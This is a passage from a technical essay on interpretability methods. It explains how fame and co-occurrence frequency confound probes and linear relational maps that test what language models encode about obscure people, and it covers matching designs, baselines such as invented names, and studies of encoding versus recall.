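Any of these counts should go on a logarithmic scale, because a few entities have enormous values. In the Wikipedia data of Gottesman and colleagues, only about 0.3% of linked entities have more than 1,000 links. The scale can change a conclusion. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) found that page views correlated at 0.37 with the factual accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B, while a thresholded logarithm of the views correlated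 at 0.65.

### Matching famous and obscure people

Suppose that 60% of the famous people in a dataset are American, but only 30% of the obscure ones are. Suppose also that a probe is right for 90% of Americans and 60% of everyone else, regardless of how famous they are. It will score 78% on the famous group and 69% on the obscure one. This nine-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of Americans in the two groups, not from popularity.

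Occupation can have the same effect, since a sample of famous people may contain more athletes and actors. So can the length of the name, because rare names often break into more tokens. Matching removes these differences:

1. Put people into cells by country, broad occupation and number of name tokens in the model being tested.
2. Within each cell, rank people by the logarithm of the chosen count.
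3. Take equal numbers from the top and bottom thirds. Drop cells that are too small, and report how many people this removes.
4. Check that the two groups are also similar in birth year and in how often a name-only classifier guesses their country.

For nationality, the count in step 2 should be the number of times the person's name and the country appear together, with page views as a second measure. If some people are obscure by one measure but not the other, the fact's frequency and the person's fame are different variables, and a regression that includes both can help separate their effects.

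Matching limits the result to the kinds of people who occur in both groups. For example, few obscure people have a one-token name, so the matched sample may contain few famous people who have one.

### Longer articles give larger candidate sets

Matching people doesn't stop the attributes rate from favouring famous people, whose longer Wikipedia articles give them larger candidate sets.

Suppose a famous hockey player has 1,500 candidate tokens and an obscure one has 300. Of the top 50 projected tokens for each player, 20 match for the famous player and 7 for the obscure one, giving rates of 40% and 14%. Suppose also that when the same two lists are compared with other people's candidate sets of the same sizes, 12 and 3 tokens match, or 24% and 6%. Subtracting these baseline rates leaves 16% and 8%. The gap shrinks from 26 points to 8, so most of it came from the size of the sets.

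Cutting the famous player's set down to 300 random tokens overcorrects. It keeps a fifth of the set and so, on average, a fifth of the matches. His 20 matches would fall to 4, fewer than the obscure player's 7, because most of the words that describe him would be gone. Random cutting is suitable for making another person's set the same size as his, but not for comparing him with someone who has a shorter article.

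A better method is to build every set from the same amount of text, such as the first 100 words of each article. The opening of a biography usually gives the person's nationality and occupation, so even a short extract contains the words we most want to find. The comparison should exclude people with no usable text, because their candidate sets are empty and they score zero whatever their representations contain.

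### When a probe trained on famous people fails on obscure ones

Probes don't need a candidate set, but researchers often train them on famous people because labels for them are more reliable. If such a probe does badly on obscure people, either the model lacks the facts or it encodes them in a form that the probe hasn't learned. Training a second probe on obscure people helps distinguish these explanations. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, both probes have equally large training sets with the same mix of countries.

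| Readout | Famous test people | Obscure test people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained on famous people | 82% | 58% |
| Probe trained on obscure people | 75% | 71% |
| Name-only classifier | 66% | 57% |

The second probe beats the name-only classifier by 14 points on obscure people, so nationality is decodable from their states too. The first probe hardly beats that classifier on obscure people, which could be mistaken for missing knowledge, but the encoding must differ in some way between them and well-known people.

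The difference may be small. If all obscure people's states are shifted in the same direction, the first probe may read the right directions but put the boundaries between countries in the wrong places. We can test this by keeping its weights and refitting only the constant for each country on a few hundred obscure people. If accuracy then rises to about 71%, the shift caused the errors.

If the second probe had also scored 58%, we still couldn't conclude that the facts were missing, because the encoding might be nonlinear. Splitting the obscure group by whether the model outputs the right nationality helps here too. If both probes fail only on people for whom it doesn't, the facts are more likely to be missing.

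### Frequency and linear encoding

There is some evidence that models encode rarer facts less linearly. Merullo and colleagues fitted LREs, the affine maps from subject to answer, for 24 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models. For OLMo they used eight checkpoints, saved after 41 billion to about 2 trillion training tokens. They scored each LRE mainly by whether its edits succeeded, rather than by its faithfulness, because an early checkpoint may give the same answer for nearly every subject, and a map can match that answer without using any information from the hidden state.

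A relation's edit score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count of its subjects and answers, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone. Edit scores averaged above 90% for relations whose subjects and answers co-occurred at least about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. Relations that passed the threshold by an early checkpoint usually already had good LREs, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the stage of training.

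Merullo and colleagues couldn't afford to retrain the models with different counts, so they don't claim that frequency causes linearity. Each of their data points is a whole relation. Countries and their largest cities are mentioned together far more often than stars and their constellations, but the two relations differ in many other ways. We therefore can't infer from the correlation whether, within one relation, a famous musician's instrument is encoded more linearly than an obscure musician's.

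Given five examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. The stars and constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. If rare pairs within a relation show the same gap, a linear readout will underestimate what a model knows about obscure subjects in particular, and LRE scores will exaggerate the difference in knowledge between well-known and obscure subjects.

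Faithfulness is less closely related to frequency. Rohweder and colleagues counted documents in the training data of OLMo 3 7B and compared the counts with faithfulness across 28 relations. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the answer alone, 0.46 for co-occurrence of the subject and answer, and 0.14 for the subject alone, which is compatible with no relationship. Their counts used exact names without aliases, and they describe the analysis as exploratory, so the order of these figures could easily change. Still, the results suggest that the answer's popularity needs checking as well as the subject's, because even an obscure person can have a common answer such as "United States".

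Their experiment on countries whose capital isn't the largest city allows a small comparison within one relation. The model named all 22 capitals correctly, but the LRE recovered 7 of 9 for countries in the original dataset and 5 of 13 for the added countries, which appear less often in text. For Kazakhstan and Tanzania, the LRE returned the country's own name. With so few countries, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

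LRE scores can also help estimate counts when a developer keeps the training data secret. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict how often an answer occurs in OLMo's training data, then applied it to GPT-J. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when the forest used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. This is too rough to sort individual entities. For example, the estimate for "Princess Diana" was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, while the true count was 27,094.

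### Which facts a model learns

Frequency also affects whether a model has learned a fact at all. Gottesman and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model answered about 7% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer co-occur frequently. Larger models did better mainly on facts with at least 100 co-occurrences. If this also holds above one billion parameters, two models of different sizes could have similar curves for obscure people and very different ones for famous people.

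A fact's co-occurrence count doesn't fully determine whether the model learns it. Gottesman and colleagues tested the model every 20,000 training steps and found that it learned 8% of the facts with one to ten co-occurrences and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000. Wording may explain some of this. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had more passages that named both the subject and the answer, instead of using a pronoun or a description. The model may therefore learn less from a hundred passages that refer to a musician as "he" than from a hundred that give his name, although both add equally to his count.

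They also found that when a prompt first stated a false answer, the model was more likely to repeat it if the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in the training data. A neutral prompt is therefore especially important for obscure subjects, and the model's own answer is a less stable label for them.

### Estimating how much a model knows about someone

The subject representation can also show how much a model knows about a person overall. Gottesman and Geva collected an average of 5.3 questions about each of 3,472 subjects and measured each model's accuracy per subject. They then ran the prompt "This document describes" followed by the subject's name, and averaged the normalised states at the last-subject position over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. With $z$ as the averaged state, their probe computes

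$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

Here $\theta$ is a trained weight vector and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits $f(z)$ to the share of questions the model answers correctly.

On new subjects, the probe's prediction correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 in six models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 13B. Raw page views correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32. Their skewed scale makes this comparison somewhat unfair, but Gottesman and Geva report that the probe also did better than the logarithm of page views, though only barely for Vicuna's biographies. No method could have achieved a perfect correlation, because with an average of 5.3 questions per subject, chance alone moves measured accuracy by around 22 percentage points when the model knows half the answers.

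The probe's predictions may partly reflect the type of subject. When Gottesman and Geva trained it on vocabulary projections, tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the prediction, and models answered more questions about politicians, athletes and films. A probe that relied on type could give every film the same high score. But the probe also worked for biographies, where every subject is a person, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. Matching subjects by occupation would show how well it separates a well-known senator from an obscure one.

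The tokens that lowered the prediction were mostly fragments, numbers and abbreviations, such as "imi", "16" and "AMPK". They ranked higher in the projections of subjects about whom the model answered no questions correctly. An attributes rate near zero for an obscure person may therefore mean the model has retrieved very little, although a low rate is weak evidence on its own.

Gottesman and Geva also found that a subject's states can contain information missing from the model's answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on text about one subject at a time, which made it worse at answering questions about others. For 85 of those other subjects, average accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, but the accuracy predicted by the probe stayed nearly the same (46% before and 49% after). They then copied the states at the subject's tokens from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, bypassing the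 layers in between at those positions. Accuracy returned to within about one percentage point of its original level. The subject's states still contained the information the model needed, but the later layers had stopped it from giving the answer.

They chose these 85 subjects because their accuracy had fallen while the prediction had not, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The model could also state these facts before the fine-tuning, whereas an obscure fact that a model has never stated might be missing from the subject's state.

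The probe can't predict whether the model will get a particular fact right. It may predict that the model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but not whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended.

### A plausible answer for a subject that doesn't exist

An LRE gives an answer for a particular fact, but it does so for every subject, including those the model has no information about. Lu and colleagues measured linearity in four instruction-tuned models and also asked those models about invented subjects, using 200 prompts for each of 15 relations. The right response was to decline, so they counted any definite answer as a hallucination. Hallucinated answers placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius and the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States.

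The models hallucinated more often on relations that a linear map fits well. The correlation between linearity and hallucination rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across models. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives the model an easy way to produce an answer of the right type for any subject. A less linear relation, such as a company's chief executive, doesn't, and the model is more likely to decline to answer.

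A simpler explanation is that guessing a country is easier than making up an executive's name. Lu and colleagues controlled for how concentrated the possible answers are and still found an association, but they acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the two explanations. They also fitted their linear maps to real subjects and didn't apply them to the states of invented subjects, so they haven't shown that the maps would give the same answers as the models.

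We can still work out what such a map would do. Let $\bar{s}$ be the average state of the subjects used to fit it. Then

$$Ws + b = (W\bar{s} + b) + W(s - \bar{s})$$

The part in brackets gives the map's answer for an average subject and is the same for every subject, so only the second part depends on the subject. If the model has retrieved nothing about Tedoso Hall, the second part can reflect only the name, and "Hall" itself suggests an English-speaking country. "United States" would then be a default answer influenced by the name, and would show that the map has learned what kind of answer the relation needs, not that the state contains a fact about the building.

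For a real but obscure subject, the default answer will sometimes be correct. When Rohweder and colleagues removed the part of the map for athletes' positions that depends on the subject, the constant part still gave the right position for 7 of 24 athletes.

Invented names provide a baseline for this. Suppose an LRE for sports returns soccer for 60% of invented athletes, basketball for 25% and hockey for 15%. Among the real obscure athletes, the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the map responds to them as it does to invented names, regardless of their actual sport, its expected accuracy is

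$$0.60 \times 0.50 + 0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.15 \times 0.20 = 40.5\%$$

An accuracy of 42% would therefore be almost no evidence that their states encode the sport. The invented names should resemble the real ones in length and apparent origin. Otherwise, the comparison also measures differences in what can be guessed from the names.

The same problem affects the model's own answers. Lu and colleagues found that for linear relations, models' definite answers about real subjects were more often correct, but their wrong answers were also more plausible. If we keep only correct answers, we will therefore keep more lucky guesses about nationality than about chief executives, and more about obscure people than about famous ones.

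### Stored facts that the model can't recall

Changing the question can also provide evidence about facts that a model fails to state. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) describe knowledge profiling, a Google Research method that needs only a model's answers, not its hidden states. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can complete the fact in a context like the one where it would have appeared in training. The model *recalls* an encoded fact if it also answers direct and reversed questions about it in different wordings, without such a context.

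In one study, 13 models answered each question eight times, with and without reasoning first. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but couldn't directly recall 26 to 34% of them. The gap in encoding between the least popular fifth of the facts and the most popular fifth was small, while the gap in recall was much larger. When these models fail on an obscure fact, they usually seem to have learned it but be unable to retrieve it.

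The encoding test probably makes models look somewhat better than they are, because the surrounding text can help them guess. A passage about Canadian hockey, for example, narrows down a player's nationality even without stating it. But the test does detect a real difference. When models designed for reasoning reasoned before answering, they got right 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed, compared with 5 to 15% of the facts they had not encoded. We would expect a smaller difference if the test measured only how well models guess from context.

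Most models that researchers can probe are smaller than GPT-5. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures were much more common in the smaller models, so an obscure person's nationality is more likely to be missing altogether from a model with a few billion parameters than from GPT-5.

A fact can also be "encoded" in this sense without being in the subject representation. The context that helps the model complete the fact may work by changing the state at the name, or entirely through other tokens. Given the name alone, the model may never retrieve the fact. Reversed questions are a clear case. "Which trumpeter recorded this album?" doesn't contain the subject's name, so it has no last-subject position to read.

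One could combine the two approaches on an open model by finding facts about obscure people that Gemma 3 encodes but doesn't recall, then probing the states at their names after a neutral prompt. If the probe beat both the name-only classifier and the invented-name baseline on these people, the model would have retrieved the facts at the name and failed to use them later. If it didn't, a likely explanation would be that the name alone hadn't triggered retrieval, though the states could also encode the facts nonlinearly.

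Such a test has to cover a group of people, because there are only a few common instruments and a probe will often be right about one obscure trumpeter by luck. The table shows what a positive result from each method would mean when a model fails to state a person's instrument.

| Method | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High co-occurrence count | The model had many chances to learn the fact | Whether it did |
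| High predicted accuracy from the subject's state | The model probably knows other facts about the person | Whether it knows the instrument |
| Attribute probe that beats name-only and invented-name baselines | The states of these people make their instruments decodable | Which individual readings are guesses, and why the model doesn't answer |
| LRE that beats the same baselines | The instruments are encoded in a linear form that fits the model's usual route to the answer | Why the full model answers differently |
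| Copying the subject's state past some later layers restores the answer | The state holds enough to produce the answer, and the bypassed layers interfere | Whether the remaining layers supply part of the fact |
| Correct completion in a context like the training text | The model can produce the fact with the right cues | Whether the context gave it away, and where the model retrieves it |
| Correct choice among several options | The model can recognise the answer | Whether it can produce the answer from the name |
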